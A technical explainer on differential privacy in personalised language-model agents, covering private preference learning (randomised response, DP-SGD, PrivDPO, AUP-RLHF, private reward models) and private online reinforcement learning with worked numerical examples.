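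This works because the service needs to know the user's other tastes but not the trait. It fails when the trait determines which action is best. If Nadia's agent must hide from the caterer that she avoids wine, it will sometimes have to order wine, and the two-type bound applies in full. The method also assumes that the trait is independent of the user's other tastes, so that removing its direct effect on the ratings is enough to hide it.

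Many cases lie in between. Suppose half of all users are observant, and 60% of observant users like noodles, compared with 40% of everyone else. If the agent always orders correctly, a caterer who sees the order can guess whether the customer is observant with 60% accuracy, up from 50%. If the secret were the taste for noodles itself, limiting the caterer to 60% accuracy would require the agent to order wrongly 40% of the time. But weak clues add up. With ten such tastes, independent within each group, the caterer would be right about whether the customer is observant about 73% of the time, and with fifty, about 92%. An agent can therefore keep such a trait fairly private from a shop that sees one kind of purchase, but not from a platform that sees them all.

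### Personalisation and privacy in 19 language models

LUNAR also includes a privacy score, which Zhang and colleagues plotted against personalisation for the same 19 models. GPT-5.1 rated each answer from 1 to 5, with higher scores for answers less likely to make the user uncomfortable. It deducted points for summarising the user's habits at length, bringing in irrelevant data from another part of their life, citing exact times and places, or drawing conclusions about their personality or values. Every model had the user's full history.

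Models that personalised more generally scored lower on privacy, but the relationship was loose. Of the ten models that scored above 3 for personalisation, six also scored above 3 for privacy, the acceptable half of the scale, and four scored below 3. Kimi-K2.6 was one of the six, with a personalisation score of 3.83, while Gemini Flash was one of the four and scored only 0.07 points higher for personalisation, at 3.90. Kimi-K2.6, Gemini Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini formed the *Pareto front*, meaning that no other model beat any of them on one score without doing worse on the other.

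These results show how tactfully an answer uses personal details, but little about what an observer could infer from it. An answer that recommends a halal restaurant without giving a reason might earn a high privacy score, although anyone who saw it could guess the user's religion. An answer would lose points for reminding Nadia what she ordered last Tuesday at 19:42, even though that tells her nothing new. The provider sees the full history in both cases.

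The judge, GPT-5.1, is another weakness. Three people rated 40 of the answers, and the judge's ranking agreed with theirs 71.1% of the time on privacy and 76.6% on personalisation. If the rankings compared answers in pairs, guessing would have reached about 50%. The judge graded both qualities, and its instructions may have created part of the conflict between them, since an answer that openly uses more of the user's records can score higher on personalisation and lower on privacy. Two of the four models on the Pareto front come from OpenAI, which also makes the judge, so the scores may be biased in their favour.

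Each of the 19 points on the plot is a different model, so the plot doesn't show what one model would lose if its developer made it more private. To measure that, an evaluator could attack the same model at several privacy settings, using a method such as UMPeek, and plot the attack's success against the quality of the service.

### Users who know they are being watched

So far, we have assumed that the user's choices show what she likes, apart from some noise. But people may choose differently when they know someone is watching. *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* (Cummings, Echenique and Wierman, 2014) studies a consumer who cares about both what she gets and what her choice reveals. She expects the observer to conclude that she prefers whatever she picks to everything else on offer.

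If a person always prefers to reveal less, any pattern of choices she makes is provably consistent with rational behaviour, even one that would normally count as contradictory. A second, stronger result assumes that she also has a fixed ranking of the options themselves, independent of what she reveals. Even then, every possible ranking is compatible with every possible set of choices, because a concern for privacy can always explain any mismatch between the two. An observer therefore can't rule out any ranking, even if he decides which options to offer her.

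The result is about which preferences remain possible, not how likely each one is. If the caterer knows that most customers don't mind being observed, a wine-free order is still good evidence that the customer doesn't want wine. Cummings and colleagues also show that stronger assumptions make choices informative again. In their additive model, choosing x from a set of options is worth

u(x) − Σ v(x, y),

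where u(x) is the value of the option and v(x, y) is the cost of revealing a preference for x over y, added up over all the options she rejected. Suppose Nadia values the wine-free menu at 5 and the other at 3. Revealing that she prefers the wine-free menu costs her 3, and revealing the opposite costs nothing. The wine-free menu is then worth only 2 to her, so she orders the wine.

This model does rule out some behaviour. Suppose she picks the wine-free menu over the one with wine when the caterer offers only those two, and again when he adds both a fish menu and a vegetarian one. She could still pick the menu with wine when he adds only the fish menu or only the vegetarian one, but not in both cases, because each added menu shifts her preference between the original two by a fixed amount. Cummings and colleagues describe a linear programme that checks a set of choices for such contradictions.

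Nadia keeps this privacy by accepting a worse dinner. An agent could distort its visible choices on her behalf, as the deceptive policies proposed by Chirra and colleagues do, but she would still get results that suit her less well.

The distortion also affects the training data. In the Bradley–Terry example, a reward gap of 0.8 meant about 69% of people chose menu A. If a fifth of those people clicked menu B because they knew someone was recording their choice, A's share would fall to about 55%, and the reward model would learn a gap of about 0.2. The agent would then serve everyone who prefers menu A less well, including people who never minded being watched. For a developer whose users distrust the system, better privacy could therefore improve personalisation, although nobody appears to have measured this effect in a trained agent.

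## Protecting users' comparisons while the reward is learned

When people click the wrong menu because they feel watched, the developer doesn't know how often this happens and can't correct for it. Most methods for protecting comparisons during training add random errors, or noise, at a known rate, so the developer can remove their average effect while each individual click stays uncertain. The developer has to decide whether to protect only the choice or the whole comparison, and whether to protect one comparison or everything a user contributed. Either the user's device or the developer can add the noise, which can go into the reward model or the policy.

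### Protecting the choice alone

*Randomised response* protects a choice between two options by sometimes recording the wrong one. The system records Nadia's true choice with probability

q = e^ε/(1 + e^ε)

and the opposite choice otherwise. A record of "menu A" is then e^ε times as likely if she chose A as if she chose B, which is the most that label privacy with a budget of ε allows.

At ε = 1, q is 0.731. Suppose 70% of users prefer menu A. Then 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.269, or 59.2%, of the records favour A. Because the developer knows q, they can recover the 70% estimate by subtracting 0.269 from this share and dividing the result by 0.462 (0.731 − 0.269).

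The division also magnifies random error. At ε = 1, the developer needs about 5.4 times as many comparisons to estimate the share as precisely as before, and this number rises steeply as ε decreases.

| ε | True choices recorded | Share that appears to prefer A | Comparisons needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 51.0% | 477 times as many |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 54.9% | 20 times |
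| 1 | 73.1% | 59.2% | 5.4 times |
| 3 | 95.3% | 68.1% | 1.3 times |

A reward model needs a similar correction. If it trained on the randomised records as they stand, at ε = 1 it would learn a reward gap of 0.37 between the two menus instead of 0.85. Chowdhury and colleagues solve this by changing the loss. If p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, their loss is

−q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p).

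Averaged over the random flips, this loss equals 2q − 1 times the ordinary loss on the true choice. With enough data, minimising it therefore gives the same rewards as training on the true choices.

Chowdhury and colleagues also tried a more obvious approach, which builds the chance of a flip into the Bradley–Terry probabilities and maximises the likelihood. They could bound its error only for ε > 2LB, where L is the maximum length of a response's feature vector and B is the maximum length of the reward weight vector. If L and B are both 1, the bound doesn't cover any ε of 2 or less. The corrected loss has an error bound for any positive ε.

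### Protecting the whole comparison

Flipping works for a choice because it has only two values, but a prompt has no opposite. To protect the prompt and the responses as well, developers usually train with *DP-SGD*, or differentially private stochastic gradient descent. It relies on *gradients*. The gradient for a comparison is a list of numbers, one per model parameter, that gives the direction in which to change the parameters to reduce the loss on that comparison. Each training step has four parts:

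1. The algorithm takes a batch of comparisons and computes a separate gradient for each.
2. It *clips* every gradient longer than a limit C by scaling it down to length C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds normally distributed noise to every entry in proportion to C, and divides by the batch size.
4. It changes the model's parameters according to the result.

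Clipping limits how far any one comparison can move the model, and the noise hides a movement of that size. The privacy guarantee covers the prompt, both responses and the user's choice between them.

This noise can keep the model from learning what it is supposed to learn. Jiang and colleagues used DP-SGD to train Qwen2.5-3B, which has about three billion parameters, with DPO on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of 161,000 dialogues, each with two replies and a recorded preference. Even with a weak privacy guarantee (ε = 16), the model learned little. On test comparisons, its implicit reward was higher for the preferred reply 55% of the time, against 64% after ordinary DPO. The average gap between the two replies' implicit rewards was 0.01, against 0.39. Training also took six times as long. The algorithm needs a separate gradient for each comparison, which ruled out the standard way of splitting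 a large model across processors.

The number of parameters is part of the problem. The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.37 per parameter, but across three billion parameters that gives a noise vector with a length of about 20,000. The sum of the 64 clipped gradients in a batch has a length of at most 64. These lengths overstate the damage because most of the noise points in directions unrelated to the task, but the model still has to learn despite the noise.

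The test was also hard on DP-SGD. Jiang and colleagues tried clipping limits from 0.1 to 100, but kept the batch size and learning rate of ordinary DPO. Larger batches would have diluted the noise, because the algorithm adds it once per batch. The result shows that DP-SGD fails as a direct replacement in an existing DPO setup, but it does not show how well a tuned version would work.

### Prompts that identify their authors

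Randomised response reduces quality much less, but the main objection to it is that it leaves the prompt exposed. In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun give the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who was diagnosed with early-onset Parkinson's disease two years ago and asks an assistant about switching medication. The prompt contains no name, but very few people fit the description, so hiding only which of two answers the engineer preferred would protect almost nothing. Cho and Sun therefore require privacy for the whole comparison, including the prompt.

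Those who defend label privacy are considering different data, in which only the labeller's choice is sensitive. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the prompts come from a public dataset, so the labeller adds only a judgment. Jiang and colleagues cite a summarisation dataset in which the prompts are public Reddit posts and a language model wrote the summaries. Adding noise to protect such text lowers the model's quality without protecting anyone. Jiang and colleagues present their method as a complement to DP-SGD for data of this kind.

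The defence works for paid annotators who judge other people's text, but not for Nadia, who wrote her own request for a menu without pork or wine. A developer who trains on feedback from users' own conversations, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's thumbs-up clicks, can't treat the prompts as public. The developer may be able to collect the data differently, for example by asking volunteers to compare responses to a fixed set of dinner requests. Label privacy would then be appropriate, but the developer would learn less about what people really ask for.

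### Protecting everything one user contributed

Both approaches protect one comparison at a time unless the developer changes them. Privacy budgets add up, so if Nadia gives 20 comparisons at ε = 1 each, her total is ε = 20, which guarantees her almost no privacy.

Zhang and colleagues show why randomised response works poorly when each user contributes many comparisons. To guarantee ε for a user with m comparisons, the system must randomise each choice with a budget of ε/m. Suppose 1,000 users contribute 20 comparisons each, and the developer promises each user ε = 1. Each choice then has a budget of 0.05, so the system records the true choice only 51.2% of the time. For a preference shared by 70% of users, all 20,000 records together are about as informative as 10 unrandomised comparisons.

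The developer would do much better to keep one comparison per user and discard the rest. Those 1,000 records, each randomised with the full budget of 1, would be worth about 186 ordinary comparisons. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' error bound for randomised response, which grows in proportion to √m for large m, so the estimate gets worse as each user contributes more comparisons.

Their own method, AUP-RLHF, makes extra comparisons useful again. It is a version of DP-SGD that works with one averaged gradient per user:

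1. The algorithm picks a batch of users and averages the gradients of each user's comparisons.
2. It runs a noisy test of whether about four-fifths of the pairs of users have averages within a distance τ of each other. If they don't, training stops.
3. It removes outliers. A user whose average is within 2τ of fewer than half the batch is always dropped, and one who is close to at least two-thirds is always kept. Between these limits, the chance of staying rises steadily.
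4. It averages the remaining gradients and adds noise in proportion to τ.

The advantage comes from τ, which can shrink as users contribute more because averaging m independent gradients reduces their random spread by a factor of √m. The noise shrinks with τ, whereas in plain user-level DP-SGD it is proportional to a fixed clipping limit. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error of AUP-RLHF falls as m grows, although their upper bound is d times the lower bound for any such method, where d is the number of features.

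The proof assumes that all users share the same reward function and differ only by chance. But people's tastes differ, and if Nadia never drinks, her gradients won't move towards the average however many comparisons she makes. If most users like wine, the algorithm may drop her as an outlier. Her choices would then be well protected, but the reward model wouldn't learn from them.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B, with privacy budgets of ε = 3 and ε = 8 per user. For summarisation, they used 1,800 users with 50 comparisons each. AUP-RLHF beat the other user-level methods, including randomised response, but at ε = 3 every private method lost to the starting model in more than half of the contests, as judged by GPT-4. AUP-RLHF's win rate for Gemma rose from 39% at ε = 3 to 63% at ε = 8. The summaries therefore improved only under a weak privacy guarantee,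 since a budget of 8 lets an observer be up to 99.97% sure when choosing between two equally likely possibilities.

The effective noise shows the same limit. With 50 comparisons per user and ε = 3, it was 0.46 for AUP-RLHF and 1.18 for plain user-level DP-SGD. AUP-RLHF lost this advantage at ε = 1, where the noise was about 2.4 for both.

### Noise on the device or at the developer

Randomised response can run on the user's device, whereas DP-SGD requires users to trust the developer with their raw comparisons. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated what it costs to do without this trust, for label privacy and a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features. With n comparisons, the ordinary error in the estimated weights is of the order of √(d/n). Privacy adds an error of the following order:

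| Who adds the noise | Additional error | Change when n rises a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| The user's device | √(d/n)/(e^ε − 1) | Falls to a tenth |
| The developer | poly(d)/(εn), where poly(d) is some power of d | Falls to a hundredth |

Under local privacy, the additional error is a multiple of the ordinary error, and that multiple doesn't depend on how many people take part. Leaving aside constants, it is about 0.6 at ε = 1 and 9.5 at ε = 0.1. When the developer adds the noise, the additional error shrinks faster than the ordinary error as the dataset grows, so in a large enough dataset privacy adds almost nothing to the total error.

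Chowdhury and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds, so these rates are the best possible in n and ε. In the central model, the bounds don't match in d, so the theory doesn't establish how many comparisons a developer needs before central noise becomes clearly better. For a small clinic with a few hundred comparisons and a large feature list, the difference could be slight.

Chowdhury and colleagues use *objective perturbation* to reach the central rate. The developer adds a random term to the loss once, before minimising it, instead of adding noise at every training step.

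### Noise in the reward model

Developers who want to protect whole comparisons can avoid much of the damage from DP-SGD by training only a small part of a model. Cho and Sun freeze an existing language model and use it to turn each response into a list of features. They then use DP-SGD to train a single layer of weights that converts those features into a reward.

Clipping is almost harmless while the reward is learned. The gradient for one comparison is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. If no feature vector is longer than L, no gradient is longer than 2L, so the developer can set the clipping limit at 2L and rarely has to shorten a gradient. A policy's gradients have no such limit because they depend on the gradient of log π, which can become extremely large when the policy gives a response a very low probability. Clipping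 then distorts the training as well as limiting each user's influence.

The guarantee extends to anything built on the private reward model alone, because post-processing can't weaken it. Cho and Sun use this for best-of-n selection, which doesn't train the policy.

A developer can also train a policy against the private reward model with PPO. This avoids further privacy loss only if the PPO prompts are public. If the prompts come from users' conversations, the policy trains on private text a second time and may reveal which prompts it was trained on, as models trained with verifiable rewards do.

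Cho and Sun also bound how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one, measured by reward minus the KL penalty. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

(1/β) · [d/n + d/(n²ε²)].

The first term is the ordinary error from learning with limited data, and the second is the error added by privacy. They also prove that no private method can achieve a better rate once n is above about d/ε. By this formula, the error from privacy drops below the ordinary error once n exceeds 1/ε², which is 100 comparisons at ε = 0.1. This is too optimistic for a real language model, because the formula omits constants that grow when the two responses in a comparison hardly differ in some direction of the feature space, which is likely with thousands of features.

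Cho and Sun compared their method with DP-SGD applied to DPO (private DPO) and with a two-stage method that trains a private reward model on half the data and a private policy on the other half. In simulations with seven features, 1,000 comparisons and ε = 1, the benefit of their method depended on β. With β = 2, the gap between their policy and the best one was 43% of the untrained reference policy's gap. The two-stage method's gap was 106% and private DPO's was 480%, so both did worse than the untrained policy. Private DPO matched their method with β = 1 and did better with β = 0.5 and only 100 comparisons.

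Cho and Sun tested the methods on a real language model, Gemma-2B-IT, using 32,000 training comparisons from HH-RLHF. They set δ to 10⁻⁵ and counted how often each method gave the preferred reply the higher score in 8,000 test comparisons.

| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward model | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| Private reward model, then private policy | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |
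| Private DPO | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first row uses the reward model's scores and the other two use the total log-probability of each reply under the policy. Total log-probability tends to be higher for shorter replies and depends mostly on what the model learned before preference training. DPO's implicit reward, which subtracts the reference model's log-probability, would have been a fairer measure. The lower two rows barely change as ε increases, which suggests that total log-probability reflects little of what the policies learned from preference training.

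Jiang and colleagues did use the implicit reward, so their experiment offers a rough check. DP-SGD applied to DPO reached 55% on the same dataset at ε = 16, with a different model. A private reward model that reaches 59% at ε = 0.5 still looks better, but the real advantage may be smaller than it appears in the table. Cho and Sun attribute the small improvement between ε = 0.5 and ε = 2 to the frozen model, whose features limit what a single layer can learn. Their only example of the answers users would receive comes from one prompt, which asks for a businessman's phone number. The system returned an invented number when it had two or four candidates and refused when it had eight or more.

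The KL penalty may also provide some privacy, as *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) argues. A policy that reaches the optimum of the PPO objective picks each response with a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). If one comparison can change any reward by at most Δ, it can change that probability by a factor of at most e^(2Δ/β). With Δ = 0.1 and β = 0.5, a single response uses a privacy budget of 0.4. Each further response uses more, and someone with the weights can read the probabilities directly, so this doesn't make the model safe to publish. The bounds in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) are further from practice because, as Jiang and colleagues note, they assume that the developer picks the final model from a finite list of candidates.

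### Noise in the policy

PrivDPO, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, adds label privacy to DPO at very little computational cost. It uses the fact that the gradient for one comparison is

−βψv.

Here v is the gradient of log π for the preferred response minus the gradient of log π for the rejected one, and ψ is the probability of the opposite choice under the policy's implicit reward. If Nadia had chosen the other menu, ψ − 1 would replace ψ and everything else would stay the same. Her choice therefore changes the gradient only along the line through v, so noise is needed only along that line.

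PrivDPO replaces ψ with one of two values:

- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability q
- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability 1 − q

The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is ψ, so on average the noise doesn't push the training in a wrong direction. For Nadia's menu, ψ was 0.31. At ε = 1, PrivDPO uses 0.89 with probability 73% and −1.27 with probability 27%. If she had chosen the other menu, the same two movements would be possible with their probabilities swapped, so either movement is at most e^ε times as likely under one choice as under the other.

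In practice, the developer multiplies each comparison's loss by a random weight, which has the same effect without computing a separate gradient for each comparison. PrivDPO therefore runs in ordinary training software and takes hardly any longer than DPO.

PrivDPO is randomised response with the corrected loss. Differentiating the loss of Chowdhury and colleagues for a DPO policy gives the same two values as PrivDPO, up to a constant factor of 2q − 1, with the same probabilities. Nadia's phone could therefore do the randomising and give her a local guarantee. The developer could also store the randomised choice and reuse it in every pass over the data with no further loss of privacy. Jiang and colleagues draw a new random weight each time they use a comparison, so two passes at ε = 1 would give a total ε of 2. They avoid this by making only one pass.

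Another reason to be careful with repeated passes is that a large model could keep growing more confident in randomised choices it has memorised. Under ordinary DPO, a comparison's weight in the gradient shrinks as the policy fits it, but under the corrected loss that weight stays at or above 1/(e^ε − 1), even if the recorded choice is wrong.

Jiang and colleagues compared PrivDPO with randomised response without the correction. The table shows how often the implicit reward was higher for the preferred reply than for the rejected one in the HH-RLHF test set.

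| Model | Uncorrected, ε = 0.5 | PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 | Uncorrected, ε = 1 | PrivDPO, ε = 1 | Ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 54.6% | 56.9% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.6% | 59.4% | 60.3% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 59.0% | 61.1% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 66.2% |

At ε = 1, PrivDPO came within 3 points of ordinary DPO for all three models. It beat the uncorrected version by 1 to 3 points. Most results come from a single random seed, and Jiang and colleagues put the variation between seeds at about one point, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

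Jiang and colleagues put more weight on the average gap between the implicit rewards of the two replies, which was often two to three times as large with PrivDPO. Much of this difference is expected, because without the correction the randomised records make every preference look weaker than it is, just as 70% became 59.2%, and the model learns smaller gaps.

PrivDPO also worked for larger models. At ε = 0.5, its accuracy on Qwen2.5 was 59.4% with 3 billion parameters, 63.2% with 7 billion, 65.6% with 14 billion and 65.2% with 32 billion. Unlike in DP-SGD, adding parameters doesn't add noise, because the noise for each comparison lies along a single line. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, answers from the three smaller models in the table beat those from ordinary DPO in 40% to 49% of contests at ε = 0.5. The loss of quality was slight for Qwen and noticeable for the other two.

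Jiang and colleagues also tried to infer the recorded choices from the trained models. They measured how much preference training improved the attack on training comparisons, then subtracted the improvement on test comparisons to remove whatever the model could have guessed from general patterns. The difference was 7 to 10 percentage points after ordinary DPO and less than 1 point after PrivDPO at ε = 0.5. They describe the attack as a simple sanity check and report only an average, so the stated ε still needs proper verification.

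The guarantee also fails if developers first train the reference model on the preferred responses alone, as they often do. Jiang and colleagues train on both responses equally instead, so this step doesn't reveal which one the user preferred. Their guarantee doesn't cover anything the starting model already learned about the comparisons, and it applies to a single comparison, not to everything a user contributed.

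P3M, another method from August 2026, adds examples about privacy to the training data and has no formal guarantee. The examples may change how a model writes about personal information, but they don't limit how much Nadia's click can change its weights. A developer who uses P3M can only report which attacks have failed so far, whereas PrivDPO's limit also holds against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

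## Learning online from many users without exposing any of them

PrivDPO and the other methods for protecting comparisons start from data that the developer has already collected. An agent that learns while it serves people keeps collecting data from each user's *episode* (the states she discloses, the actions the agent takes and the rewards she gives), and it has to protect those episodes from the first user onwards.

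### How one rating reaches the next user

Suppose an agent recommends whichever of two restaurants has the higher share of good ratings. So far, 7 of 10 people liked the wine bar and 13 of 20 liked the garden restaurant, so the agent sends Nadia to the wine bar. If she likes it, its share rises from 70% to 73%, and the agent sends the next user there too. If she doesn't, its share falls to 64%, just below the garden restaurant's 65%, and the agent sends the next user to the garden restaurant.

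The users before and after Nadia can together work out her rating without knowing the counts. If the agent sent the user before her to the wine bar, he rated it well, and the agent then sends the user after her to the garden restaurant, Nadia must have disliked the wine bar, because his good rating can't have turned the agent away from it. An observer with several accounts can also set up this test by entering fake ratings until the two restaurants are almost level.

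### Planning from noisy counts

Vietri and colleagues designed PUCB (Private Upper Confidence Bound), the first private agent of this kind with a proven limit on its losses. PUCB keeps separate running counts of actions, next states and rewards for each step of the episode. It divides the next-state and reward counts by the action counts to estimate how likely each next state is and how much reward to expect.

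The agent then plans *optimistically* by adding a bonus to each action's estimated value, with larger bonuses for actions it has rarely tried. It works backwards from the last step of the episode to find the actions with the highest totals. An action can be chosen because it has done well or because it has rarely been tried, so the agent keeps exploring until it has evidence against the alternatives.

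PUCB plans only from noisy versions of its counts and reward sums, and enlarges the bonus to allow for the noise. Let n be the noisy count for an action and E a limit on the error of any count. The usual part of the bonus shrinks like 1/√n, and the part added for privacy shrinks roughly like E/n. While n is below 2E, the action keeps the maximum bonus of H, the number of steps in an episode. Since each step gives at most one unit of reward, H is also the largest total reward possible in an episode.

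In the privacy proof, the noisy counts act as a public billboard, and each user's actions depend only on the billboard and her own data. If the billboard is differentially private, the agent satisfies joint differential privacy, which limits what its actions for other people can reveal about any one user. For a simpler problem with one action per user, *Vanilla Policy Optimization Is Both Optimal and Differentially Private* (2026) requires standard differential privacy for the complete published record of predictors and policies. A developer who releases every version of the policy needs this kind of protection.

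The PUCB proof may establish a privacy guarantee of 2ε instead of ε. Vietri and colleagues assume that one user can change the visit counts by at most H, because an episode has H steps. But their definition of privacy replaces one user with another, which can remove H visits and add H different ones, for a total change of 2H.

### The tree mechanism for running totals

The counts change after every episode, so the agent has to release new totals each time. Adding the same random number to every total isn't enough to protect a user. Suppose the number is 12.3, and the user before Nadia sees a total of 412.3. The user after her contributes 1 and sees 414.3. If these two users compare totals, subtracting cancels the noise and leaves 2. The second user knows that 1 of this is his, so the other 1 must be Nadia's. Vietri and colleagues use this kind of collusion to show that the guarantee has to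 cover earlier users as well as later ones.

PUCB uses the *tree mechanism*. For 1,024 users, it computes a partial sum for each user, each block of 2 users, each block of 4, and so on up to all 1,024. Nadia belongs to one block of each of the 11 sizes, so her record enters 11 partial sums. The mechanism adds noise to each partial sum once. To get the total for the first 700 users, it adds the noisy sums for consecutive blocks of 512, 128, 32, 16, 8 and 4 users. Each total uses at most ten noisy terms, compared with up to 1,024 if every record had its own noise.

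But each partial sum gets only an eleventh of the privacy budget, so its noise is 11 times as large. The table shows the resulting standard deviation of a late total when each record lies between 0 and 1, ε = 1, and the noise follows the Laplace distribution, the usual choice for counts.

| Where the noise goes | 1,024 users | About 1 million users |
|---|---|---|
| On every running total, drawn afresh each time | 1,448 | About 1.5 million |
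| On every record | 45 | 1,448 |
| On the tree's partial sums | 49 | 133 |

The tree is no more accurate than adding noise to every record when there are 1,024 users, but its error is about 11 times smaller with a million, and this advantage keeps growing with the number of users.

PUCB also has to divide its budget among the steps and the three kinds of total, which makes the noise even larger. Take a small problem with ten states, five actions, five steps and ε = 1. If the error limit E is allowed to fail 1% of the time, its formula gives about 24,000 for 1,024 users. An action has to reach a noisy count of 48,000 before the agent uses its data, and 1,024 users can't produce that many visits. Every action would keep the maximum bonus, and the agent would learn nothing. The actual noise is far smaller than E, but an agent that relies on the proof has to use E.

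### Why the cost fades in one model and not in the other

Under joint differential privacy, users trust the agent with their raw episodes. *Local Differential Privacy for Regret Minimization in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Pike-Burke and colleagues, 2020) removes the need for that trust. The agent sends its current policy to the user's device, which applies it to her true states and returns only noisy counts. Adding noise to the episode itself would produce sequences of states that could never occur, and the agent might learn nothing from them. Counts avoid this problem because the noise averages out when the agent adds up many users' reports.

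Researchers measure the cost by *regret*, the total reward lost compared with acting optimally from the start. Vietri and colleagues' bound for PUCB has one term for ordinary learning and another for privacy. Chowdhury and Zhou (2021), in *Differentially Private Regret Minimization in Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, found gaps in the proof and argued that the learning term should be larger by a factor of √S, where S is the number of states. They also gave an algorithm that achieves the smaller bound. Qiao and Wang (2022), in *Near-Optimal Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning*, then reduced the learning term to the lowest value possible even without privacy. With A actions and K users, and leaving out constants and logarithms, their bounds are as follows:

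| Who adds the noise | Regret from learning | Additional regret from privacy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent (joint privacy) | √(SAH³K) | S²AH³/ε |
| Each user's device (local privacy) | √(SAH³K) | S²AH³√K/ε |

Only the privacy term depends on ε. Under joint privacy it doesn't grow with K, apart from logarithms, so the amount per user falls as more users arrive. Under local privacy it grows as fast as the learning term, so adding users doesn't shrink it relative to that term. The two differ because the tree keeps the error from noise in a count at about H/ε for any number of users, while the separate errors from K devices add up to about H√K/ε.

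For the problem with ten states, five actions and five steps, an agent can lose at most 5 per user. At ε = 1, the formulas give these losses per user:

| Users | Learning | Joint privacy adds | Local privacy adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.79 | 6.25 | 625 |
| 1 million | 0.079 | 0.063 | 62.5 |
| 100 million | 0.0079 | 0.0006 | 6.25 |

Any figure above 5 is useless as a guarantee. The joint bound becomes informative at around 14,000 users, and the local bound only above 150 million.

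These are upper bounds, and the unavoidable loss may be much smaller. Vietri and colleagues prove that privacy adds a loss of at least order SAH/ε for every jointly private agent, which is 250 in this example, compared with 62,500 in the upper bound. Some loss is unavoidable because a private agent can't drop a bad action based on a few users' reports, since its decision would reveal what they reported. It has to keep offering the action to more people.

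Garcelon and colleagues prove that regret under local privacy must be at least of order H√(SAK)/min(e^ε − 1, 1). At ε = 0.1, this minimum is 9.5 times the minimum without privacy. Above ε = 0.69 the two minimums are equal, so nobody has shown that the large extra regret under local privacy at ε = 1 is unavoidable. Garcelon and colleagues suspect that much of it is unavoidable, at least for agents that estimate how the environment responds.

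Simulations show the same general pattern, but in tiny environments. Garcelon and colleagues tested their local algorithm with two states, two actions and two steps, using privacy budgets (ε) of 0.2, 2 and 20. At ε = 0.2, regret was still growing almost in proportion to the number of users after 100 million episodes, though the loss per episode was falling. One type of noise did better than the others but used δ = 0.1, which is far too high for a credible guarantee.

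Qiao and Wang used RiverSwim, a test problem in which an agent tries to move upstream through six states. Over 50,000 episodes of 20 steps, joint privacy added a small, roughly constant loss, while the local version stayed far from a good policy for much longer. A real assistant has to handle many more states. A calendar with 20 slots, each free or taken, already has about a million, and the privacy term grows with the square of that number.

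### Shuffling as a middle course

The *shuffle* model puts a trusted intermediary, the shuffler, between the users and the agent's server. Each device adds a little noise to its report, and the shuffler collects a batch of reports and sends them to the server in random order. Because the server can't tell which user sent which report, each device needs less noise to protect its user than it would without the shuffler. A network of relays can also do the shuffling, using cryptography so that no single relay learns the order.

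Chowdhury and Zhou analysed this model for linear recommendation problems in which each user receives only one action. Their bounds show that when the number of users rises a hundredfold, the loss with shuffling grows more slowly than under local privacy but faster than with a trusted learner. Their agent updates its policy once per batch, because shuffling a single report would not conceal who sent it. Batching also suits real services, where a developer may prefer to update an app once a month instead of after every user.

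Shuffling helps only if users accept a weaker guarantee against someone who intercepts their reports before the shuffler mixes them. Garcelon and colleagues give the local budget as roughly ε + ln(n) for a batch of n users, where ε is the budget after shuffling. With 1,000 users and ε = 1, the local budget is about 7.9, which lets an interceptor be up to 99.96% sure which of two equally likely episodes a report came from. If the developer fixes a strict local budget in advance, shuffling doesn't reduce the loss.

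### Beyond tables of counts

An agent with too many states to list can describe each situation by a limited number of features. If it learns a linear model of how the environment responds, it can still use the tree mechanism, because it needs only running totals from past users. Its regret then grows like √K, as it would without privacy. If it learns the value of each action directly, every update has to reuse data from old episodes, and privacy losses accumulate. The best established regret bound for this case grows like K^(3/5), so a hundredfold rise in users increases it about 16-fold.

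Papers from 2022 and 2025 claimed to reduce this to √K by updating the policy only when the agent's information had roughly doubled. He and Zhou found errors in both proofs. The argument requires that the measured information never fall, but the privacy noise can make it fall. The agent may then update more often than the proof allows, which undermines both the privacy accounting and the regret bound. Chowdhury and Zhou had raised a similar objection to another paper on shuffled recommendations. A developer who adopts an algorithm with data-dependent updates should check how its proof counts those updates.

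He and Zhou's own method, published in May 2026, works with any finite list of candidate value functions, including non-linear ones. It scores each candidate by how well it fits past episodes and how much reward it predicts, and picks one at random with a probability that rises exponentially with the score. Because every update reuses old data, the agent updates only once per batch of users. With 10,000 users in batches of 100, the first user's data enters about 100 updates instead of 10,000. If the total privacy budget is ε = 1 with δ = 10⁻⁶, each update can use an ε of about 0.0095. Larger batches allow a larger ε per update but keep users on an outdated policy for longer. The best batch size gives regret of order K^(3/5), the same as in the linear case.

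They illustrated the method with a small simulation of four steps, two actions per step and 243 candidates. The table shows how many episodes passed before each agent had incurred 95% of its total regret.

| Task | No privacy, update after every episode | No privacy, batches | ε = 8 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 13 | 24 | 37 | 127 |
| Hard | 31 | 34 | 87 | 218 |

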